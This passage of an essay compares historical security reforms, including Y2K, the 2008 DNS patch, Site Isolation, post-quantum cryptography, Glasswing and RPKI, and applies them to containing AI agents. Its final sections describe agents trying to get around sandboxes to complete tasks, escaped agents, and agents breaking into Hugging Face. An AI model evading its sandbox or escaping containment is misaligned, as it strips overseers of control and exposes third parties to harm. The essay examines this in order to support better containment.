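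The algebra is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that if one side holds back, the other deploys immediately and at exactly the same risk. Suppose instead that the rival would take a few more months and use them to raise the chance of safety from 90% to 92%. Holding back would then reduce the risk, so the loss from a disaster would no longer cancel out, and its size would matter a great deal. If the potential loss is $500 billion, going first is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least $22 billion. If the potential loss is $5 trillion, the prize must be worth at least $122 billion. There is little reason to expect the two risks to be exactly equal, especially as Tan assumes that safety improves with research time.

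Tan also considers a company that believes it is more careful than its rival. The worse such a company expects a disaster to be, the more reason it has to go first, so a warning shot could speed it up. Both sides may well believe they are the more careful one. A warning shot could therefore slow the race or accelerate it, depending on what each side thinks of the other, and it would make no difference only in a narrow case.

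Tan acknowledges other limits of the model, including that it has only two players and that both would suffer equally from a disaster. Tan also discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon with nearly the opposite result, that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan's explanation is that the rivals in the RAND model have not started racing, while those in Tan's model already have. Which model applies is a factual question about what each side expects the other to do, and it can't be answered from either model.

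Competition between today's agent companies differs from this race in two ways. First, a company that spends an extra month on containment may lose some customers, but it is unlikely to lose everything. Microsoft, for example, stayed in business after it stopped most work on a major version of Windows in 2002. Second, when an agent causes damage, the company responsible usually suffers more than its competitors do, and much of its loss is therefore not offset by theirs. Competitors may even gain from the damage, as Apache stood to gain from Code Red and Nimda.

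Tan's point about warning shots still holds in a weaker form. An incident is more likely to change a company's behaviour if it also changes what the next one will cost that company. Gartner's advice to customers changed that cost for Microsoft without any new law.

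## Security reforms that came before the harm

Waiting for an attack makes most sense when losses are small enough to survive and frequent enough to learn from. People sometimes act first because they expect a loss too large to survive and too rare to learn from. They rarely get much credit, because when a repair succeeds the harm never happens, and the warning looks like a false alarm. They have also seldom acted on foresight alone, since somebody had usually already suffered a smaller version of the harm.

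### The year 2000 date repair

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. On 1 January 2000, a pension program that calculated ages by subtracting these two-digit years would therefore change the listed age of someone born in 1935 from 64 to minus 35.

Bob Bemer, an American programmer, warned in print in 1971 about programs that stored years as two digits. Few people listened, partly because they assumed that companies would replace those programs long before 2000, but many companies didn't. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, revived the warning in a 1993 magazine article, "Doomsday 2000". The first failures followed soon after, because some programs deal with future dates. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

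The repair was tedious because programmers had to search old code for dates, then either expand years to four digits or tell the program to treat low numbers as years after 2000. The second method was cheaper but only postponed the problem. In 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the repair between 1995 and 2001, or roughly $365 per resident. The federal government's share was about $8.5 billion. The research firm Gartner had forecast a worldwide cost of $300 billion to $600 billion. All these figures are rough because many companies replaced ageing computers a little early and counted the whole price as date repair.

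Lobbying could not move the deadline, so officials had less need than usual to force companies to act. They mainly had to get people to share information and push the ones who were late. In February 1998 President Clinton created a council to do this under John Koskinen, a former budget official. Many companies' lawyers were telling them to say nothing about their readiness, so in October Congress passed a law that made it harder to use statements about readiness against a company in court. Bank regulators sent examiners to every bank. The World Bank helped pay for a small international centre where national coordinators could exchange information.

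Very little went wrong on the day. The United States lost the use of some spy satellites for several hours because of a fault in a ground computer. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff didn't notice the error for months.

People have argued ever since about whether the spending was necessary. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued in 2005 that most of it was not. Italy, Russia, South Korea and many small businesses had spent comparatively little and had few serious problems. Quiggin thought most organisations could have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them.

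Countries that spent little on Y2K repairs had few failures, which is good evidence against the more frightening predictions but weaker evidence that the repairs were unnecessary. Those countries often depended less on computers, and much of their software came from American and European suppliers that had already fixed it. Testing also found some real faults. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its car plants, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out.

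The Y2K repairs were probably necessary for large, old systems that calculate with dates, such as payrolls and bank accounts, and excessive for much else. A shop with one computer could reasonably have waited, but the banks could not, because they would all have needed the same specialists in the same week. Nobody knows how much of the $100 billion went to necessary repairs.

### The 2008 flaw in the internet's naming system

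When someone types a bank's web address, their computer looks up the numerical address of the bank's machine through the Domain Name System (DNS). In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found a practical way to make many DNS servers accept false addresses. An attacker could have sent the bank's customers to a copy of its website, or diverted a company's email, without breaking into either one. The flaw was in the design of DNS, so most suppliers' products had it.

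Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, who had long been responsible for the most widely used DNS software, about the flaw. On 31 March, 16 people from the main suppliers and a few other organisations met in secret at Microsoft's headquarters. They agreed to release their fixes on the same day, because a fix from one supplier would have shown attackers what to look for in the others' products. They did so on 8 July. CERT, which had been set up after the Morris worm, published the joint warning and so helped to prevent another incident.

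Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public about the details until a conference on 6 August. The details stayed private for 13 days, until 21 July, when a researcher published a good guess and Matasano, a security company that Kaminsky had briefed, briefly posted a full explanation by mistake. Working attack tools appeared within days. By the end of the month, someone had used the flaw against an AT&T server in Texas, sending some of its users to a fake Google page full of advertisements.

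The 13 days gave operators time to repair their servers. Kaminsky had put up a web page where people could test their servers, and in the first few days 86% of the tests found the flaw. By 24 July the figure was 52%. People who used the page were presumably more worried than average, so the share of all servers still unrepaired may have been higher.

The fix mostly took engineers' time, though no one has published a total cost. It slowed some busy servers, and Microsoft's version cut off internet access for users of ZoneAlarm, a popular firewall, until the firewall's maker released an update.

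The 2008 DNS fix is only partly an example of reform before harm. Researchers had warned about false DNS answers since the early 1990s. In 1997 Eugene Kashpureff, protesting against the company that then controlled the registration of most web addresses, used an older weakness of the same kind to send the company's visitors to a rival site. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer, had recommended the 2008 defence for years and had built it into a competing DNS program, which didn't need the fix. The other suppliers adopted it only after Kaminsky had shown them an attack that worked.

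It is fairly certain that the fix prevented a good deal of fraud, though nobody knows how much, because attackers had working tools within two weeks and many large networks had already repaired their servers by then. The fix was a stopgap that made false answers much harder, but not impossible, to pass off, and researchers found a way around it in 2020. The more complete remedy is for the owner of each address to sign the answers. Engineers had been working on that since the 1990s, and the 2008 scare helped get the central directory signed in 2010, but most web addresses still aren't signed.

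### Browser isolation

Microsoft stopped work on Windows to look for flaws after the worms had struck, whereas Google designed its Chrome browser, released in September 2008, on the assumption that flaws would remain. A browser needs a huge amount of complicated code to read whatever websites send it. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, that code runs in a sandbox with almost no access to the user's files, and a smaller, more trusted part of the browser handles everything else. A malicious page that takes over the sandboxed part should still be unable to install a program.

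Adam Barth, Collin Jackson, Charles Reis and the Chrome team tested the idea in 2008 against flaws that people had recently found in other browsers. They estimated that the design would have contained about 70% of the most serious ones, those that let an attacker run any program they liked. (A year later Barth was the lead author of the paper on the advantages of reactive security, so the two approaches are evidently compatible.)

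Chrome's sandbox came after the harm it addressed. Criminals had been infecting computers through browsers for years, and Google's researchers had found millions of malicious web pages. Microsoft had added a weaker form of isolation to Internet Explorer in 2006. The sandbox was early only in that Chrome's users had it from the first release.

Site Isolation is a better example of a reform that came before the harm. The original sandbox protected the computer from a web page but did much less to protect one website from another. A bank's page and a stranger's advertisement could share a process, the unit an operating system uses to separate running programs. If the advertisement took over that process, it might read the bank's data. Reis, who finished a doctorate on this subject in 2009, helped lead a Google project to give each website its own process. The project took years, partly because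 ordinary pages often include pieces from several other sites, and those pieces still have to work together.

On 3 January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of flaws in the design of most modern processors that could let one program read another's secrets. A malicious page could in principle use Spectre to read data from other sites in the same process without exploiting a bug in the browser. The engineers had designed Site Isolation for a different attack, but it was also the best defence against Spectre. Google had offered it to cautious businesses in December 2017, and by July 2018 had turned it on for 99% of desktop Chrome users. Mozilla, which had to do much of the work after Spectre, brought a similar design to Firefox in late 2021.

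The last stage was not entirely independent of Spectre. One of the flaws' discoverers worked at Google and told the processor makers in June 2017, so Google had about seven months' notice, which was too little time to build Site Isolation.

Google found that Site Isolation increased Chrome's total memory use by about 10% to 13%, or 200 to 260 megabytes for a browser using two gigabytes. Phones have less memory, so in 2019 Google turned it on only on Android phones with enough memory, and only for sites where people log in. This limited version increased memory use by 3% to 5%.

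The benefit is much harder to measure. There are no confirmed reports of criminals using Spectre against large numbers of browser users. That may be because of Site Isolation, because browser makers quickly made the attack harder in other ways, or because criminals had easier methods. Site Isolation still serves its original purpose of protecting one site's data when an attacker takes over another site's process, so it was a safer choice than a defence against Spectre alone would have been.

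### Encryption that can withstand a quantum computer

Most secure connections have long depended on two families of encryption, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problem behind RSA and a related one behind elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a machine.

In 2016, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, asked for replacements for the encryption methods that a quantum computer could break. Cryptographers proposed 69 that met its conditions, then spent years trying to break each other's work. Several failed, including SIKE, which researchers broke in an hour on a laptop. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024, thirty years after Peter Shor proved that the older methods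 were vulnerable.

The new methods have spread unevenly. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, reported that more than half of the human traffic it received used quantum-resistant encryption. Most of those people had done nothing to get it, because Google had turned it on in Chrome and Apple had turned it on in the iPhone, while Cloudflare supported it at the other end. But that figure covers only the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a program, have barely started to change. It makes sense to protect key agreement first, because a spy can record traffic today and decrypt it with a quantum computer in 2035, but can't forge a signature until they have that computer.

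In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems, other than national security systems, to the new methods would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. The cost to everyone else is probably far higher, but no good estimate exists.

#### HAWK

NIST also wanted more signature methods in reserve, because two of the three it first chose relied on lattices, a type of mathematical grid. It opened an extra competition in 2022, according to Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to round 3 of NIST's additional digital signatures process*. Nine candidates reached the third round on 14 May 2026, including HAWK, a fast design that also used lattices but in a new way.

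HAWK had survived two years of expert review when an Anthropic researcher who was not a specialist in lattices set Claude Mythos Preview to work on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding and checking an attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Breaking the smallest version of HAWK would take about 2³⁸ steps, roughly 67 million times fewer than the 2⁶⁴ cryptographers had expected. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but restoring the original level of security would require doubling the size of the keys, which would remove much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals.

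Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. Another cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after publication, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). No product used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it.

How much the AI mattered is uncertain, and it may have saved years or a few days. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A person also reached similar results later the same week. Experts might well have found the weakness before NIST chose HAWK, since the competition exists to find such weaknesses.

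#### The call for immediate upgrades

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged everyone who owns, runs or supplies US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to quantum-resistant methods. One new reason was that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affected some cryptography already in use. The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the call the same day. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, a cryptographer called such a warning "quite rare".

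In a statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies are keeping the details and their methods secret. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, gave the broadest description. Asked in effect what to worry about, he wrote "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Officials have not gone that far. The NSA did not declare any method broken, and it suggested larger RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

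NIST started the project because of quantum computers, but AI found weaknesses in the old methods first. The replacements were therefore ready for a threat their designers did not have in mind. The new standards rest on different mathematics, and NIST (2026) says it remains confident in them.

The new standards are not beyond doubt, though. On 30 November Anthropic had published research that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of them, though it posed no practical risk (Otto 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). Some early reports described this as the discovery that had prompted the NSA to act, but Anthropic and OpenAI say the two are unrelated. Because the new methods may also weaken, organisations need to know where they use encryption and be able to replace it without rebuilding everything around it.

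The government had already set deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant cryptography. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order the White House issued in June, requires agencies' most important systems to use the new methods for agreeing keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new equipment for national security systems must support them from 1 January 2027. The order also calls for a draft purchasing regulation for contractors by 19 December. A regulation would be harder to cancel than the memoranda behind the software attestation forms.

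Anthropic and OpenAI say they have brought their own migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Their earlier schedule suggests that even companies central to the discovery had not considered the migration very urgent.

Earlier harm helped here too. In 2012 researchers found that spies had disguised malicious software as a Microsoft update by exploiting MD5, a method that cryptographers had considered broken for years. The attack showed the danger of replacing broken methods slowly. The harm from quantum computers may also have begun, because the NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Upgrading encryption can prevent this harm for messages people send afterwards, but it can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded.

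### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to its model Claude Mythos Preview before the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models soon. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits for using the model and about $4 million for open-source security, according to Value The Markets' *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than $100 million to provide, because it sets their price.

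Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in roughly the first six weeks, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. AI Brief's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing after early partners find 10,000 severe flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* lists power, water, healthcare and communications among their industries.

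Repairs went more slowly, especially in open-source software. By 22 May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some of the delay was normal, since maintainers usually have 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. But several told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. The PHP project met the same bottleneck, and a model that is better at finding flaws makes it worse until somebody pays for the repairs.

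In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check.

Some of Anthropic's claims have since become easier to check. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but the ledger contained 2,736. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the discrepancies are in Anthropic's own data.

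Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of its checked findings are genuine, because the ledger has more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. That comparison is a little unfair, because withdrawing a mistaken report takes less time than repairing a real flaw, and the 247 are only 9% of the ledger, which fits Anthropic's claim. But maintainers had yet to confirm a fix for most of the rest, so the share of mistakes could still rise.

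The clearest example of harm avoided is the fix for a flaw in wolfSSL, a free encryption library used on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker pass off a fake website as a real bank's. The maintainers have fixed it, but each device stays vulnerable until it gets the new version. Nobody knows whether an attacker would have been first to find this flaw, or any other on the list. Many of the flaws would probably never have caused trouble, but with thousands of serious ones, it would be surprising if they had all been harmless.

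Glasswing came long after Heartbleed and Log4Shell had shown how much harm one flaw in shared code could do. Attackers had also already used AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Glasswing did come before models as capable as Mythos Preview were widely available, but probably not by long. By August another company's programme had helped find the critical flaw in PHP.

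It is also doubtful whether Glasswing counts as a reform. Most of the fixes will last, but the credits will run out and programmers will keep writing new flaws. Anthropic's one commitment that could outlast the credits is to scan every open-source package it adopts for its own use, but it has not promised to pay anyone to fix what it finds.

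## Which conditions separate early reform from late reform

The people behind the early reforms usually had something that was hard to argue with: a date on the calendar, Peter Shor's proof or Dan Kaminsky's working attack. Willis Ware and James Anderson had only their reports, and most of the internet still ran on insecure computers when the Morris worm struck. That suggests one condition for early reform, and the other cases suggest four more:

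1. Accepted proof or a deadline. Every security team has a long list of things that might go wrong, and a manager can put off a vague warning indefinitely.
2. Few actors who can act. Sixteen people can meet in one room and agree on a date, while ten thousand companies will mostly wait for each other.
3. A ready remedy at tolerable cost. People who believe a warning but have no remedy can only worry.
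4. Losses that fall on those who can prevent them. Otherwise one party pays for the repair and another benefits.
5. Someone with power to require the remedy. Persuasion rarely reaches everybody, and one careless supplier can expose thousands of customers.

### Eight cases compared

The table scores each case just before the harm, or just before the reform if that came first. A disaster is strong proof of the danger, so scoring the late cases afterwards would make them all look as if they had that proof beforehand.

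| Case and reform | Result | Proof or deadline | Few actors | Ready remedy | Own losses | Power to require | Most disputable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm: secure computers | Late | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Result: if the reform is CERT and the harm is a malicious worm, the reform came early. |
| Microsoft worms: secure development | Late | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Remedy: Microsoft had a security team from 2000, but not yet the full method. |
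| Heartbleed: money for OpenSSL | Late | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Losses: the companies that could have paid did suffer, but each had only a small share at stake. |
| SolarWinds: rules for agencies and suppliers | Late | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Proof: officials had worked on component lists since 2018, but nobody had shown them this attack. |
| Year 2000 date repair | Early | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Remedy: the method was simple, but $100 billion in one country stretches the word "tolerable". |
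| Naming-system patch of 2008 | Early | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Few actors: a few suppliers wrote the fixes, but a great many network operators had to install them. |
| Browser isolation: Site Isolation | Early | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Proof: researchers had described the danger, but Spectre came to light only when the work was well advanced. |
| Quantum-resistant cryptography | Early, unfinished | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Proof: Shor proved what a quantum computer could do, not when anyone would build one. |

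If a yes counts as two points and a partly as one, the early cases score 7 out of 8 for proof and the late cases score 3. The early cases also score higher for a ready remedy (7 to 4) and for few actors (5 to 2). The two groups score almost the same for losses (4 to 3) and the same for power (4 each).

The result for power is surprising, because power mattered so much after Colonial Pipeline and Equifax. Perhaps power mainly determines how quickly reform follows harm. TSA had held its emergency power for nearly twenty years but left pipeline cybersecurity voluntary until the Colonial Pipeline shutdown.

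The "losses" condition may matter more than its score suggests when many organisations have to act. The date repair is the only early case marked "no" for "few actors", and the only one of all eight cases marked "yes" for "losses". A company that fixed its own payroll program got most of the benefit itself, even if other companies did nothing.

Microsoft in 2001 and Google with Site Isolation scored the same on the five conditions but had opposite results. The most likely explanation is that Google's engineers had already seen criminals attack browsers for years. An earlier, smaller harm may therefore be a sixth condition, though adding a condition for every case that doesn't fit would let us explain any outcome.

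### Internet routing as a test

Internet routing is not among the eight cases, so it can serve as a test. The internet consists of roughly 75,000 separate networks. Each announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and they generally accept the announcement. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it, and the announcement leaked abroad. Within minutes, at least two-thirds of the world's networks had started misdirecting their YouTube traffic to Pakistan, according to Goldberg's *Why Is It Taking So Long to Secure Internet Routing?* In April 2010 China Telecom wrongly claimed 15% of the internet's address blocks for 18 minutes, apparently by mistake.

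After that, nobody could seriously doubt the problem, and a remedy called Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) was becoming available. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with the record.

Networks took it up very slowly. In 2014, by Goldberg's figures, the records covered about 4% of routes. *SoK* (2024), a survey of research on RPKI, puts coverage in 2019 at about 12.6% of address blocks. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) gives 60.3% of routes for early 2026, eighteen years after the YouTube incident. (APNIC is the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.)

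Routing meets the condition for proof but not those for few actors, losses and power. Goldberg points out that no central authority can order thousands of independent networks to do anything. Only PCCW, the company that connected Pakistan Telecom to the rest of the world, could have stopped the false announcement with the simple filters then available. It had little reason to install them, since the outage hurt mainly YouTube and its viewers. *SoK* describes the resulting deadlock, in which RPKI use stays low because operators don't adopt it when few others have.

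Geoff Huston wrote in The ISP Column (2019) that the fixes that fail need nearly everyone to take part, bring shared but not necessarily individual benefits, and give early adopters no clear advantage. In APNIC's *Is secured routing a market failure?* (2022), he concluded that a network would benefit only once every network had joined. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for accidental errors. Kentik, which sells network-monitoring software, reports in *China Rolls out the ROAs* that a route that fails the check rarely spreads beyond a third of the internet, because many of the largest networks reject it. Huston was thinking partly of deliberate attackers, who can get around these records by forging the rest of a route. Adoption of the signed records that would catch some of those forgeries is starting just as slowly. About 0.5% of networks had one at the start of 2026, according to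 APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

The remedy itself, RPKI, was partly to blame for its slow adoption, so operators who hesitated were not necessarily lazy. The White House's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024) called RPKI mature and blamed slow adoption on poor understanding, low priority and administrative obstacles. Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner (2024), in *RPKI*, disagreed that it was mature. They had found that one of the four main programs for checking the records rejected Amazon's because of an optional field, which left more than 6,000 of Amazon's address blocks unprotected on any network using that program. Kentik describes a mistake in North Korea's records that cut off the whole country's small internet.

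So proof was not enough without cooperation among thousands of networks, which roughly fits the table. China is an exception. Its coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, after the national registry published records for a few giant carriers. With so few organisations involved, China did in months what had taken other countries a decade. It is unclear whether anyone ordered the carriers to take part.

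The American government had authority over its own networks but did not use it. The FCC's *Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress; Secure Internet Routing* (2024) cites an earlier count in which valid records covered 36% of traffic from other American networks and less than 1% of traffic from the federal government's. The commission, which regulates communications companies, proposed that nine of the largest carriers file quarterly progress data, but it proposed no industry-wide deadline. Pressure from business partners may have had more effect. Gorman, in *Routing Security Update*, attributes recent growth in North America partly to service providers that require their customers to publish records.

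### How far to trust the table

There are only eight cases, and the three with a clear yes for proof are all early. If proof were irrelevant, this would still happen by chance one time in 14. Someone who tried five irrelevant conditions, each with three yeses, would have about a 31% chance of finding at least one whose yeses were all early. Even that figure is too low, because it assumes that the person choosing the conditions did not already know the cases.

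Whoever scores the cases also knows how each one ended, which makes it easy to notice how persuasive Kaminsky was in the case of the 2008 patch and how few people were paying attention to OpenSSL. "Accepted proof" is especially vulnerable to this hindsight bias, because the best evidence that people accepted a proof is that they acted on it. Researchers had warned about false DNS answers since the early 1990s. If the suppliers had responded then, those warnings would probably now count as proof.

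The cases also influenced each other. Microsoft hosted the secret 2008 meeting a few years after worms had forced it to change its practices, and CERT, which was created in response to the Morris worm, published the joint warning. Because the eight cases share people and lessons, they provide less evidence than eight independent cases would.

The table includes almost no cases in which engineers quietly fixed a dangerous flaw before anyone noticed. Some must exist, but nobody wrote histories of the disasters they prevented. The table also leaves out nearly all well-founded warnings that people ignored without a disaster following, and there must be many of these. If some of them involved accepted proof, few actors and a cheap remedy, the table overstates the effect of these conditions. It is better used as a list of likely obstacles than as a forecast.

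### What is different about agents

*Agentic AI Security*, a blog post from March 2026, argues that agent security is repeating the history of computer security much faster. Early personal computers let any program overwrite any other, so defenders had to look for suspicious patterns until designers built boundaries into the machines. Agents similarly lack a boundary between instructions and data. The comparison is good except that, if David C is right, language models may never get built-in boundaries.

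A few companies make the leading agents, which favours early reform. OpenAI keeps Codex's network access off by default, which protects every customer who leaves the setting alone, just as Windows XP owners eventually got a working firewall. But customers still decide which databases and email accounts to connect, and they can use agents from other suppliers. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

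The developers also warn the public about their own products, whereas Microsoft first responded to Gartner by saying that its web server was as secure as anyone else's. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, OpenAI employees told a security conference that the summer's events were a "watershed moment". Dean Ball, OpenAI's vice-president for strategic futures, wrote that malicious people would soon deploy swarms of agents deliberately. Customers and officials may accept such warnings more readily from a developer than from a critic, though some will take them as advertising.

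Other differences make early reform harder. Two-digit dates could not adapt when programmers fixed them, and the Morris worm could use only the methods its author had given it. An agent that fails at one approach can try another, and it may try to get around its sandbox to complete the task. A sandbox that has held ordinary programs for years may therefore fail to hold an agent, and one that holds this year's agent may fail to hold a later one.

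New models come out within months of each other, while security standards take years. NIST took eight years to go from asking for new encryption methods to publishing the first standards. A containment rule that took that long would describe agents nobody used any more. To stay relevant, the rule would have to specify a result, such as keeping an agent away from live customer data, and leave the method open. After a year of complaints, TSA shifted its pipeline rules toward this approach.

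Some of the harm may also be permanent. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, but it can't recall leaked medical records or bring back a patient who died during an outage. An organisation can learn from an attack only if it survives. And if developers are in a race like the one Tan describes, expecting a worse disaster may not slow them down.

Cautious customers could allow some extra time for reform. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. Its evidence includes a hospital tool that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. But that part of the essay concerns models that make predictions about people. A hospital that would never let AI diagnose patients might still let a coding agent maintain its computers, and both could put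 patients at risk.

AI agents look much like Microsoft in 2001 and Google with Site Isolation on the conditions in the table. A few companies control the defaults, the proof and the remedy are partial, and much of the loss would fall on other people. Microsoft's reform came late and Google's came early, so the table does not predict whether agent containment will come early or late.

### Three views of warning shots

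A warning shot could supply the proof that settles the matter. The Foundation for American Innovation is optimistic about this and draws on the work of Charles Perrow. In 1984, after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that even flawless management can't prevent occasional "normal accidents". He wanted society to consider redesigning or abandoning such systems. The Foundation reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It thinks society may reasonably decide that rebuilding everything would be worse than an accident, and should learn as much as possible from each accident.

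In this view, the Morris worm was fortunate because it did relatively little damage. It was a domestic accident, and investigators could work out what its author had intended, whereas a hostile government would not have explained itself. The Foundation wants a similar effort to understand the escaped agents of 2026, and prefers building teams that can respond to the next escape to banning whole categories of experiment. It concedes that CERT's network took until 2005 to mature and that there is much less time now.

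The Morris case supports this only in part. The worm led to the creation of a small response team, but the insecure computers stayed in use. The xz backdoor also did little damage, and engineers understood it well, yet the response received little money. Accidents that do little damage seem to lead mostly to small reforms, and no one can ensure that the next accident will be minor.

Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, expects far less in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). He treated COVID-19 as a practice run. The pandemic killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. If governments could not then agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, he saw little hope that they would coordinate on AI. Only a few scientists backed that research, while AI has enormous commercial interests behind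 it and its danger is more abstract. Soares wrote that advocates had achieved "approximately nothing" despite a serious effort.

Several readers objected that this was only one example. One listed cases where governments did act, including the Y2K date repair, the response to the September 11 attacks and the tracking of asteroids. Another said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years to pass a significant law, so 2022 was too soon to judge. A defender replied that Soares considers advanced AI harder than any of those problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

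The pandemic is also a poor test of accepted proof, because people still disagree about whether research contributed to it. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that warning shots work mainly on people who have already thought about what such an event would mean, and that several have failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. One contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* would be convinced by a capable model that subverted security measures in a way that only misaligned goals could explain. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were capable, but people can still disagree about their goals.

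Soares's pessimism seems more justified for a worldwide halt to AI research than for containment. A halt would require rival governments and companies to give up something valuable together, but a developer can change a default on its own, and most of its customers will hardly notice.

The third view puts less weight on learning from any particular warning. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) says that resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, "must become central". In their earlier essay, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They point out that society dealt with computer worms through better software, automated testing and faster repairs rather than by restricting access to computers. Microsoft's history fits that description, but those improvements came after worms had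 cost billions of dollars. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was painful and that government action might have reduced the harm.

They are also wary of extraordinary government intervention, which they describe as restricting people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdening people who are not directly responsible, and bypassing the normal lawmaking process. Any early reform that restricts people has the first feature. But a containment rule need not have the other two, because it would burden the company whose agent might do the damage, and a legislature could pass it in the ordinary way.

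Resilience is difficult because it depends on schools, hospitals, power companies and several levels of government, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that Washington is good at coordinating them. But a hospital that can work on paper for two days benefits even if no other hospital prepares. In this respect resilience is more like the date repair than like routing security. It would also help limit the damage from accidents, as the Foundation's argument requires. Working on paper can't undo the theft of records, however, so the hospital would still need to contain its agents.

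## Why companies that use agents put containment off

Companies seldom have to buy anything extra to contain a coding agent in late 2026, because several of the main products include a sandbox. Even so, *The agent security gap*, a June survey by VentureBeat, found that only 30% of the companies surveyed isolated their riskiest agents. Two of the five conditions might explain this. Containment may be more of a burden in practice than its price suggests, or the people who could set it up may not expect to bear the losses if an uncontained agent does damage.

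### What the agents ship with

| Product | What a new user gets by default | What takes a further decision |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A sandbox without network access; the user approves anything beyond it | Network access; automated review of requests |
| Claude Code | An automated check on each action, on individual and team plans | The sandbox |
| GitHub Copilot | Prompts for approval | The sandbox, in public preview since June |
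| Zed | A sandbox without network access | Anything the agent asks for beyond it |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine for the code the agent runs | Which folder and which other services the agent can reach |

Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned its sandbox on for everyone in release 1.14. The sandbox covers the commands the agent runs and the web pages it fetches, but not the agent's file-editing tool or any other agent the user connects.

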